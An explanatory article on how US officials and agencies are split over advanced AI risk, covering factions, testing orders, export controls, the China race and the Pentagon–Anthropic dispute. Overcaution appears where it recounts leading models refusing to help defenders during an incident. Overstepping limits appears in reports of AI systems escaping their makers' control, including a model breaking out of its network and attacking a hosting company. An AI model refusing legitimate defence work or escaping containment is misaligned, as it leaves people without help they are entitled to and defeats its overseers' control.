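# How the US government is divided over whether AI can become seriously dangerous

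## Who in Washington deals with AI risk, and what do they disagree about?

The United States has no single regulator for artificial intelligence. Roughly ten offices in the White House, the Cabinet departments and the intelligence services share the work of judging its dangers and responding to them, and Congress can pass laws that bind them all. The officials who run these offices disagree, often sharply, about whether advanced AI could do serious harm. Their arguments mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general AI systems at a given time. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build the leading models, and through 2025 the Trump administration's policy was largely to leave these companies alone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and a mostly theoretical debate became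 a practical problem for the White House.

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot create powers that Congress has not granted, and the next president can cancel it. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests, and his Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to examine models by agreement with the companies. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, on the grounds that it was heavy-handed and would stifle innovation, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Three days later he signed another order against Biden's remaining AI policies. Schwartz, in *Trump's AI Agenda Collides With Reality*, treats that order as the start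 of the administration's anti-regulation programme. The institute survived, and companies have dealt with it voluntarily throughout. In June 2025 Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### The offices and what they can do

Commerce has the most direct powers. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) says the department holds many of the administration's main policy tools. It includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which decides what technology American firms need a licence to export. The bureau's rules had long covered advanced chips, and in June 2026 Commerce applied its export powers to AI models themselves. CAISI, also part of Commerce, tests models before the public can use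 them but has no authority to hold them back. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and says it had no permanent leader in November 2026.

Treasury's interest in AI risk comes from the banks' dependence on old and complicated software, and Secretary Scott Bessent has built a large role on that interest. The department does not oversee the testing of models, but under an order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump signed in June 2026, it runs a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that much of the government's cyber expertise is outside Treasury.

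The White House offices mostly coordinate and advise, and their influence depends on access to the president. The chief of staff has no special legal authority over AI but can decide whose advice reaches the president and in what order. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* calls Susie Wiles, who held the post until November 2026, the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the preceding eight months. The National Economic Council, under Kevin Hassett, coordinates economic policy, and one of its aides, Ryan Baasch, has worked to have federal law override state AI laws. The National Cyber Director, whom the Senate must confirm, advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across the agencies. Sean Cairncross, a former Republican Party official, held that job from August 2025 to November 2026. One person familiar with the administration's thinking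 told Axios that the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, is a shop of "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory authority.

The Pentagon buys AI systems and sets the terms on which it will use them. It can also designate a company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that the supplier endangers national security, which can bar it from government work. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, breaks codes, spies on electronic communications and protects government systems, so its staff are well placed to judge how dangerous an AI hacking tool is. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) lists the NSA among the agencies that must build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The Director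 of National Intelligence coordinates the spy agencies. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) notes that Trump also made the current director, Jay Clayton, "AI czar" in October 2026, with the task of pulling the government's AI work together.

Congress writes the statutes, sets the budgets and confirms senior officials. Only Congress could require AI testing in a way that a later president could not cancel alone, and it has not done so. Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Stephen Miller's 6 key priorities as White House chief of staff*, expects them to investigate the administration.

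### Four dangers

Officials who talk about "AI risk" may mean quite different things. In 2026 the White House was most concerned with misuse, meaning people using AI to cause harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons. The cyber threat became more concrete with Mythos, a model that Anthropic described as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Bessent worried about what criminals or hostile states could do to banks and power grids with such a tool.

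Another worry is capture by an adversary, meaning that a rival state, in practice China, will obtain American models or the chips to build its own. This overlaps with misuse, since the rival would presumably use a captured model for hostile ends, but the usual remedy is different. An official worried about misuse may ask whether a model is safe to release at all, while one worried about capture asks who will be able to get it.

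Loss of control means harm done by an AI system acting against the intentions of those who run it. Many AI researchers write about this danger, but worry about it has less open support in the administration than worry about other AI dangers. Trump has publicly called warnings that AI could wipe out humanity a "hoax", according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). Some powerful people close to him have taken the idea seriously, however. Hausenloy (2025), an AI policy researcher who described the administration's factions that April, recalled that Elon Musk, then still an adviser to Trump, put the chance of AI "killing everyone" at 10 to 20 percent. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump himself asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to the Associated Press.

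The last of the four is economic shock, meaning large job losses or a financial crash. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), relaying The New York Times, describes officials privately debating whether AI could destabilise the economy while the president publicly dismissed safety concerns.

An official who mainly fears that China will get ahead has a reason to speed up American companies, while one who fears losing control of AI systems has a reason to slow everyone down. Hausenloy found this tension even among people who agreed about China, some of whom wanted to win by speeding up American development and others by obstructing China's. He argued that the more an official feared advanced AI itself, the more the second approach would appeal to them.

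### Three disputes that reports often merge

People in the administration disagree about whether a given AI danger is real, what the government should do about it, and which office should do it. A person's position on one of these questions is a poor predictor of their position on the others. Headlines about an administration "at war with itself" over AI tend to treat all three as a single disagreement.

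David Sacks, the best-known opponent of AI regulation in Trump's circle, accepts that AI poses a cyber danger but does not think this justifies government review of American models. Sacks is a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI and crypto czar until early 2026 and has since advised the president from outside the White House staff. In May 2026, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) quoted him telling Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months, and that "we need to take steps now to harden our systems." He argues that reviewing American models would do nothing about the Chinese ones.

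Bessent and Cairncross are the clearest case of officials who agree about the danger but fight over whose office should handle it. Both wanted a government response to Mythos. According to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, both were in the group, led by Wiles, that tried to save an executive order on pre-release testing after Trump had called off its signing. But Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, cite a senior White House official and two other people who said that the two already "disagreed over their respective lanes". By mid-June the quarrel had got worse. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Cairncross believed that Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies believed that Cairncross lacked urgency.

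The complaint about urgency means the two men disagreed about how soon the danger would arrive, as well as who should be in charge. In these accounts, neither man doubted that Mythos-class models threatened critical infrastructure. On paper Bessent won, because the order Trump eventually signed gave the clearinghouse to Treasury and left the cyber director's office with a consulting role.

A larger dispute of the same kind, over whether Commerce or the intelligence agencies should test frontier models, lasted all year. In this dispute, choosing the agency also partly determines the policy. Commerce officials argued that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if spy agencies did the testing, while security officials argued that a model able to break into computer systems was their responsibility.

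### The camps, and why a single line misplaces people

The most widely repeated map of the factions comes from Politico, which published it at the end of May 2026 on the word of two senior White House officials who asked not to be named. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn* passes on much of what they said. They divided the White House's arguments on AI among three groups:

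- A hands-off camp, with Sacks as its leading voice, thinks regulation is a greater danger than AI, chiefly because it would slow the United States against China.
- Security hawks see powerful models as dangerous in an adversary's hands and want tight government control of access. The officials put Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth here, along with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. One called them "AI hawks who are afraid of it".
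- A voluntary-testing camp wants companies to give the government an early look at new models without a legal duty to do so. Wiles and Bessent belonged to this one, though an official added that Wiles was "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road".

Cairncross, in their telling, was "caught in the middle" between industry and the needs of national security.

This map leaves out populist politicians and activists on the right and left, who distrust AI companies and want binding limits on them. They had little formal power in the White House but were vocal outside it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, described the contest over AI on the right as the most brutal fight in Washington (Mitchell, 2026, *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*). In May, he and more than 60 allies urged Trump to make testing of advanced models mandatory. The Next Web instead divided the sides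 by institution: Commerce, the intelligence agencies and pro-industry aides. Both versions can be true, since Politico grouped people mainly by the policy they wanted and The Next Web by who they wanted to carry it out.

Officials also don't always stay in the factions where earlier accounts placed them. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described the factions again in October, when Trump set up a task force on what he calls "super intelligence". It puts some officials in the same place as the two earlier accounts did, and one in a quite different place.

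| Official | Politico, late May, via The Daily Beast | WIRED, around the start of June | Curi, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Hands-off | Opposed the testing order | Wary of rules that slow development |
| Pete Hegseth | Security hawk; thought the order too weak | No mention | No mention |
| Emil Michael | Security hawk | On the sidelines; wanted early access for the Pentagon | Wary of rules, alongside Sacks |
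| Susie Wiles | Voluntary testing, leaning hawkish | Led the push to revive the order | Encouraged some oversight |
| Scott Bessent | Voluntary testing | Pushed to revive the order | Encouraged some oversight |
| Sean Cairncross | Between the camps | Pushed to revive the order | No mention |
| Howard Lutnick | No mention | Small part in the order | No mention |

Reporters described Michael in May as frightened of what AI could do and in October as an ally of the people who want it left alone. He may have changed his mind, the reporters may have spoken to people who see him differently, or he may have held one position throughout. An official can want the Pentagon to have the best models first, want China never to have them, and want no new rules on the American companies that make them. These views are consistent, but they don't fit on a single scale from "worried" to "unworried" because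 fear of an adversary is a separate matter from domestic regulation.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's position is even harder to determine. On chips he has been among the least restrictive people in the Cabinet. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) reports that Trump at one point directed him to pursue limits on Nvidia's chips, and that he resisted because he expected a trade war with China. When Commerce did publish a tighter chip rule in November 2026, the text attributed the drafting to Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent had already complained in public that other officials wanted restrictions but "Commerce has the pen." Yet Lutnick signed the June letter placing export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down its most powerful models. Axios described the letter as, in effect, a licensing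 regime. He had played little part in the much milder testing order, and WIRED was told this was partly because CAISI already gave him early access to new models. His record seems to reflect a desire to protect trade with China and his department's reach more than a settled view of how dangerous AI is, though this is an inference from his actions and others are possible.

Several people on these maps have since left their jobs. Stephen Miller, previously deputy chief of staff for policy, replaced Wiles in November 2026. Cairncross left later that month, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting cyber director. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, had already joined OpenAI.

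### How far to trust anonymous accounts

Most of what the public knows about these disputes comes from anonymous sources, and Cairncross's departure is a fair test of how reliable such accounts are. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) first reported it in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 19 November. Two sources told them that the parting was amicable, that he did not want to serve another two years, and that he was leaving early so the Senate could confirm a successor before Democrats took control.

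The next day, *Kirsten Davies replaces Cairncross as US national cyber director* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that account alongside several others. Two White House officials had told Axios that Miller pushed Cairncross out, and one added that Cairncross lacked the cyber credentials for the job. A person close to the White House told Reuters that the president "fully supported firing" him. Two people told Semafor that Trump had backed a dismissal, but two others, including a senior White House official, said Cairncross had resigned voluntarily.

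All of these people agreed that he was leaving, but they disagreed about why, and each account served someone's interests. Saying that he lacked credentials, after a week of technology outages across the country, put the blame on him, while saying that he left on good terms protected his reputation. The Politico map also needs to be read with care. One of the two officials behind it defended the abandoned testing order at length, said that "we did get an agreement" from the companies to abide by it, and insisted that the order was only postponed. An official who has just lost a decision and hopes to reopen it has reason to describe the lost proposal as the sensible middle between two extremes. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, whom the same official accused of first supporting the order and then going behind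 colleagues' backs to stop it, did not respond to a request for comment.

Other sources risk more by speaking out and have less to gain from it. The former officials who told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had begun reporting informally to the White House wanted to protect current employees from repercussions. An executive who criticised the review policy to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) feared angering the administration, a fear the paper noted was shared by many in the industry. Such fears weaken the suspicion that these sources are simply seeking influence, though they don't show that the claims are true.

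Official denials of division are not automatically more trustworthy than leaks. When Axios reported friction between Commerce and the White House science office in September, a spokesperson called it "fake news", and through May and June officials usually said the president's team was united. But in November Trump told reporters on the record that there were "two different views" in the dispute between Bessent and Lutnick over chips.

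Anonymous reports are most reliable on events that leave public evidence. An unnamed source told Axios in May that CAISI's staff had been ordered to take down a web page announcing new testing agreements, and anyone could see that the page was gone. The account of Sacks's call to Trump on the morning of the cancelled signing is also fairly reliable. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) compares it with Trump's own explanation that day, that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and the two are consistent. Several outlets reported the call, but they may all have spoken to the same few people, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Anonymous claims about motives and private beliefs are much weaker, and officials' public words and signed documents are better evidence of both.

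## Why do some officials think the danger is exaggerated?

The hands-off camp set most federal AI policy in 2025 and still shapes it, although two of its leading figures, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, have left the White House staff. Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the White House's senior AI adviser until summer 2026. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council remains, and Axios described him in June as "carrying the torch" for Sacks and Krishnan. Vice President JD Vance gave the camp's best-known speech.

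### How the camp came to set policy in 2025

Krishnan told a legal podcast in July 2026 that he and Sacks arrived already believing that the Biden administration had looked only at existential risks. They also thought it had kept allies away from American technology, which was the wrong way to compete with China (Law, disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*). China came up before Krishnan had taken his oath, when colleagues called him in to explain DeepSeek, a new Chinese model that seemed to perform well at low cost.

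Three weeks after the inauguration, Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, a line that Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalled a year later. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. But he conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window", according to The Daily Signal, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse by adversaries, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

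In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which Krishnan largely developed. The government's web page for it, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It argues that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. Krishnan says the plan's 30 or so pages also address the technology's risks, based on the view that more innovation was the best way to handle them.

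The camp also opposed state AI laws. Krishnan complains that California and New York can in effect write the rules for the whole country, and that a start-up would need a compliance department before it could launch anything. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a measure that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any rule on AI, according to LawAI, a legal research group. A later version would have denied states a share of $500 million in broadband money if they enforced AI rules over the next ten years, CIO Dive reported. Congress dropped the provision. Republicans tried again in November through the annual defence bill, and on 11 December Trump issued an executive order. The Daily Signal reported that he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also told Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to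 recommend federal legislation that would override those laws. Two Republicans, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, objected.

The legislative framework that followed in March 2026 was only partly deregulatory. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* points out that five of its seven pillars call for new federal action on subjects such as child safety and fraud. The deregulatory part is narrow and concerns the development of frontier models. Kratsios said that month that the administration did not think it could override state laws without attaching other protections, according to Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a 'give and take'* (2026). Congress had not passed the legislation when Krishnan spoke in July.

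Sacks gave up the czar's post in late March 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent filled the gap, and Tech Brew describes them as more security-minded than Sacks. But Sacks kept his influence. His call to Trump stopped the May order on testing, and one anonymous source told Axios that he then won concessions in the June version. Testing before release would last at most 30 days, companies would take part voluntarily, and the order would cover only advanced models. Baasch pushed for the sentence that rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* reported that Sacks publicly praised the finished order for that prohibition. Jay Clayton, who became czar in October, said that a new task force would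 have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Political Wire, *New AI Czar Unveils Goals*, 2026).

### Who doubts the danger, and who fears the remedy

These officials oppose regulation for different reasons. Trump has gone furthest in denying the danger. In September 2026 he blamed new safety warnings on "negative forces" who were raising things that "won't happen" (Basu, *Washington's AI paralysis*, 2026). Sacks is sceptical about mass unemployment and runaway machines but takes the cyber threat seriously. He told CBS News that month, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

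Krishnan accepts more of the danger than either of them. On the podcast he said that the government may hold back a model that threatens national infrastructure and still reject a permanent approval process. He recalled Vance asking who would protect a water treatment plant in Indiana that has no large security budget. Kratsios told G7 ministers that "complete de-regulation" would not deliver AI's full benefits, according to Fox News.

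Officials who think AI is harmless should change their minds after seeing it break into a bank, but an official could accept everything Anthropic said about Mythos and still oppose a licensing agency on the grounds that it would do more harm than AI. Krishnan supports this second view with examples from other industries. He cites the slowness of the Food and Drug Administration, and says regulators approved no nuclear reactor for more than thirty years before Trump's return. That overstates the case, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, but approvals were rare. Sacks similarly complains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Both sides can find examples,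 so the comparison settles little until someone specifies what an AI regulator would do and how long it could take.

### If America slows down, does China win?

These officials rely most on the argument that caution could lose the United States its AI lead over China. The first premise is that the lead is small. In 2025 Sacks said China was perhaps three to six months behind, and by June 2026 he put the gap at six to nine months (Moriarty (2026), *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The second is that a lost lead is hard to recover. Sacks told The Hugh Hewitt Show that whoever builds the biggest ecosystem wins a technology race, because developers and users become locked in. The third is that American rules do not bind Chinese laboratories. If all this is right, a cautious policy at home carries a large risk of its own, which supporters of caution tend not to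 consider. At Davos in January 2026 Sacks warned that pessimism about AI could itself lose America the race (Fortune (2026)).

Sacks repeated the warning that summer, after the White House had asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of its GPT-5.6 model and had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models. He wrote that Trump had said a year earlier that the way to win was to favour innovation, and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that two separate security evaluations had found that Chinese systems already matched the best American models on cybersecurity. If so, keeping an American model from the public may deprive defenders of a tool that attackers can get elsewhere.

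The argument that safety checks would lose the race with China is strong against long or unpredictable delays but weak against a short, fixed one. Sacks's acceptance of the 30-day window fits this distinction. A 30-day test is short compared with a lead of six to nine months, and the delays don't add up from one model to the next, because a company can train its next model while officials examine the last one. An open-ended suspension of the kind Anthropic faced is much more damaging. Tech Brew notes that China already requires regulators' approval before a model's launch, which makes it hard to argue that any such requirement loses the race, although Chinese officials look largely for forbidden political content.

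Another reply, from Hausenloy, is that beating Beijing does no good if the United States then loses control of its own systems. He also quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who said that if killer robots are coming, he would prefer American ones. That preference makes sense if the robots obey their owners, but their nationality matters much less if they might not.

Officials who fear China may favor either speed or caution. Their choice depends on how dangerous they think AI is, and on whether they think the United States keeps its lead mainly by developing AI faster or by denying China what it needs to compete.

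The hands-off camp has no single position on whether to deny China American technology such as chips. In September 2025, Krishnan told Axios for *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that winning means most of the world uses American chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share." By that measure, selling a chip abroad is a gain because the buyer comes to depend on American technology. Krishnan applies this mainly to allies, but the same logic can extend to China, where Nvidia's sales take customers from Chinese chipmakers. The administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 but later lifted export controls on AI chips, a change The Week's *AI* credits to Sacks's advice.

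Critics on the right say that selling chips to China gives up the American advantage. Hawley told The Daily Signal that beating China means limiting its use of American technology. Steve Bannon accused the industry's allies of trying to hand the Chinese Communist Party the whole ecosystem. Vance's Paris promise to safeguard chips fits Hawley's view at least as well as it fits the sales policy. Those who want companies to be free both to build AI at home and to sell chips in China have to argue that depending on American chips weakens China more than the chips strengthen it. That may be true of chips a generation or two old, but it is harder to believe of the best ones, because they also believe that a few months' lead in capability is very valuable.

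Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, create a similar problem. Once a developer publishes one, nobody can recall it. The camp has long favoured these models. The Action Plan told a Commerce Department agency to find out what prevents smaller businesses from using them, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. By mid-2026, however, Chinese companies made many of the best ones, and Chinese models held several of the top places on the usage rankings of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. If market share is the measure of victory, American companies that switch to cheap Chinese models are helping China win.

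Krishnan wants American developers to build better open models, and does not propose restricting Chinese ones. He cites an incident from July 2026, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its network and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. By his account, the leading closed American models refused to help the defenders because the work looked like hacking, so they used a Chinese open model, which worked well. Officials who want to obstruct China see open release differently. Hausenloy explains that it gives China, which has strong engineers but less computing power, work that it would otherwise have to pay for. Most of the controls that worry Sacks, such as staged access or testing before launch, also do not work on open-weight releases, so a government that restricts only closed models may push users towards Chinese open ones. That is a drawback of restriction, but leaving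 American developers unrestricted does nothing to contain the Chinese models either.

### Are the companies raising alarms to shut out rivals?

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Vance raised this suspicion in Paris, saying that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Harrison (2025) quotes the passage with approval. In October 2025 Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was chiefly to blame for a "frenzy" of state laws that hurt start-ups (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

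Vance raised the subject again in September 2026, after Amodei and other laboratory heads had called for a slower pace. He said it was "a little bit weird" that so many leading companies were begging for regulation, and that it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". According to Prokerala's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), he did not name any company or say what hidden motive he suspected. In the same exchange, he said that the warnings concerned him and that the White House and Congress should agree on rules.

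Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also disputed the charge, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The wider industry's behaviour is better evidence than denials from the accused and a supporter. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes how firms that declared themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 later dropped that position. If safety rules reliably helped big companies crush small ones, most big companies would presumably have kept asking for them.

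By 2026 Sacks was making a more careful version of the argument. He allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological but said the result was still regulatory capture, because regulation "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome" (MRC Free Speech America (2026)). This version doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, and it rightly assumes that lawyers and audits cost a firm of fifty people about as much as a firm of five thousand. Legislators can reduce this problem by writing rules that apply only to the most advanced models, and Sacks himself reportedly secured such a limit in the June order. Such a rule affects the incumbents first, though a challenger would also have to comply once its models were as advanced.

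The camp's descriptions of the market are also hard to reconcile. In March 2026 Baasch told an antitrust conference that concentration did not seem to be a problem, because the country had "at least five frontier AI labs" constantly overtaking one another (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). Six months later Sacks called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. The market may have narrowed, but each description suited its speaker's argument, Baasch's against antitrust enforcement and Sacks's against the companies' proposals.

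Every side of this debate has commercial interests at stake. That is a reason to check each side's claims, though a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, moved to sell its stakes in Meta and in Elon Musk's xAI when he joined the White House. The firm was an early investor in companies including SpaceX and Palantir, according to PYMNTS, and investors in young companies generally gain from light rules. Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's former employer, backed a $100 million political fund that campaigns against strict AI safeguards. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump political committee, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to such ties. Nvidia profits from selling chips to as many countries as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI could gain from rules that slower or poorer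 rivals cannot meet, and from a reputation for having models so powerful that governments must take notice.

### Could worried companies simply slow down?

When the laboratory heads called for slower development of the most advanced AI, Sacks told them to go ahead, writing that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. He objected to what they wanted in exchange: an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). House Speaker Mike Johnson likewise said the companies don't need Congress to slow themselves down.

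The usual answer is that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. Suppose two laboratories both think it would be safer if both slowed down. If only one does, it loses customers, staff and investment to the other, and the dangerous model still gets built. So neither slows down, though both would prefer to do so together. On this view, a company can sincerely ask for a rule that binds everyone while declining to act alone, just as a factory owner may support a pollution law without being the first to install filters.

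The strength of this answer depends on what the companies want most. If each would race ahead as soon as the others slowed, only an outside authority could hold a deal together. But if each would slow once it could be sure of the others, they need trust and a way to check on each other more than they need a law. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who worries about AI far more than Sacks does, makes a similar point in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026). She asks what makes coordination so hard when four of the people apparently caught in the race are themselves warning of a huge and imminent risk. The excuse that nobody else would agree became weaker after September, with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company all calling for restraint.

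Sacks's version still has two serious gaps. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a pact among rival laboratories to hold back models could look like one. Telling companies to agree while refusing them legal protection exposes them to lawsuits. The pact also wouldn't cover developers outside it, including those in China. By Sacks's own account of the race, a voluntary American slowdown would give up the lead as surely as a compulsory one. He may have meant the suggestion mainly as a test of the companies' sincerity, but that leaves open what they should do if they are sincere.

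He does offer liability as a way to discipline companies. Liability has the advantage of needing no licensing office and making a company pay for its own mistakes. But courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Amodei describes. The White House has also been working against part of this remedy. According to Just Security, the state laws the White House most wants to override include those that impose reporting duties on frontier developers and potential liability for catastrophic harm. Ordinary product-liability claims might survive, depending on how Congress writes the law.

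Sacks is less absolute than his posts suggest. In an interview with Bloomberg, relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he said the United States should set some standards for transparency and auditing, as long as the auditors had no ties to the AI companies. His position is fairly close to that of some of the members of Congress he is seen as opposing. They still disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop a release based on an audit's findings.

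### Did the earlier warnings prove false?

"The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote in August 2025. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) sets out his reasons. He argued that the leading models were clustered at similar levels, whereas pessimists had expected one model to start improving itself and leave every rival behind. He said power was spreading because open models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost. Smaller companies were also building specialised products on top of the general models. People still had to supply context, check the output and choose the goals, and he said the models were "still at zero" on setting their own objectives. He concluded that predictions of mass job loss were as overhyped as artificial general intelligence.

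This was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, and specific forecasts that failed should count against the people who made them. Some of the reasons look weaker now. Within a year Anthropic had built Mythos, and Krishnan himself was calling the OpenAI incident perhaps one of the first real cases of a model escaping containment. Platformer, whose columnist discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, contrasted the administration's near-contempt for AI safety in early 2025 with its second thoughts after Mythos. The evidence on jobs was less clear. Lichtenberg cites a survey showing a 140 percent jump in layoffs in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates", but employers have their own reasons for choosing what to blame for layoffs.

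Competition between laboratories counts against the fear that one company or machine will take over everything. It doesn't protect against misuse, and it may increase the danger, because attackers can try several similar models and each company has a reason to hurry. The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence when the systems keep changing. Most of the serious warnings were about machines more capable than those of 2025, so the lack of a disaster with weaker models could not have refuted them. But if no year without a disaster can ever count against a warning, officials can't tell a sound warning from a false one. A warning is useful to them only if it specifies a capability and a date by which a test should find it.

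## What do the Pentagon's leaders fear, and why does the NSA differ?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering, assume that advanced AI is powerful. In February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that their model, Claude, had "exquisite capabilities", and at the same meeting he threatened to bar the company from defence work. Both men worry about who controls such a model, and in 2026 they distrusted Anthropic, an American supplier, more openly than anyone else.

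### A fear about whose hands the model is in

Security hawks fear that a powerful model will reach China and that a supplier will be able to limit how the American military uses it. Most of the evidence that Hegseth and Michael hold the first fear comes from anonymous officials who described them to Politico. Reporters have explained the danger more fully than either man has. In *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, Sanger, Volz and colleagues (2026) wrote that China may be months away from its own, cheaper equivalent of Mythos. Such a model could strengthen hacking campaigns like Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, in which Chinese hackers got into American communications, water and power systems during the Biden years.

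Michael set out the second fear in a four-page memorandum of 2 March 2026, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The Pentagon would then be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

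Like Michael, a researcher worried about loss of control would call the models black boxes and suspect hidden tendencies in them. But the researcher thinks a model might act against everyone's intentions, including its maker's, whereas Michael expected Anthropic to cause the trouble. He did mention "drift", a gradual worsening of a model's behaviour, but he attributed it to new data that the company would introduce.

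An official who fears that AI itself may go wrong will see a company's tests and limits as protection for whoever uses it, while one who thinks the danger lies in who controls AI will see those limits as a weakness, because they give a private company some say over a weapon. The second official can consistently demand that no foreigner have access to a model and that no contract clause restrain an American commander. This view may also explain Michael's apparent shift between May and October.

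The hawks' view gives little guidance about a model that fails while Americans are using it under a contract with no restrictions. Much of Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons concerned that kind of failure.

### How the contract dispute unfolded

The Pentagon had few complaints about Anthropic before the quarrel. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means letting software choose and attack targets without a human decision.

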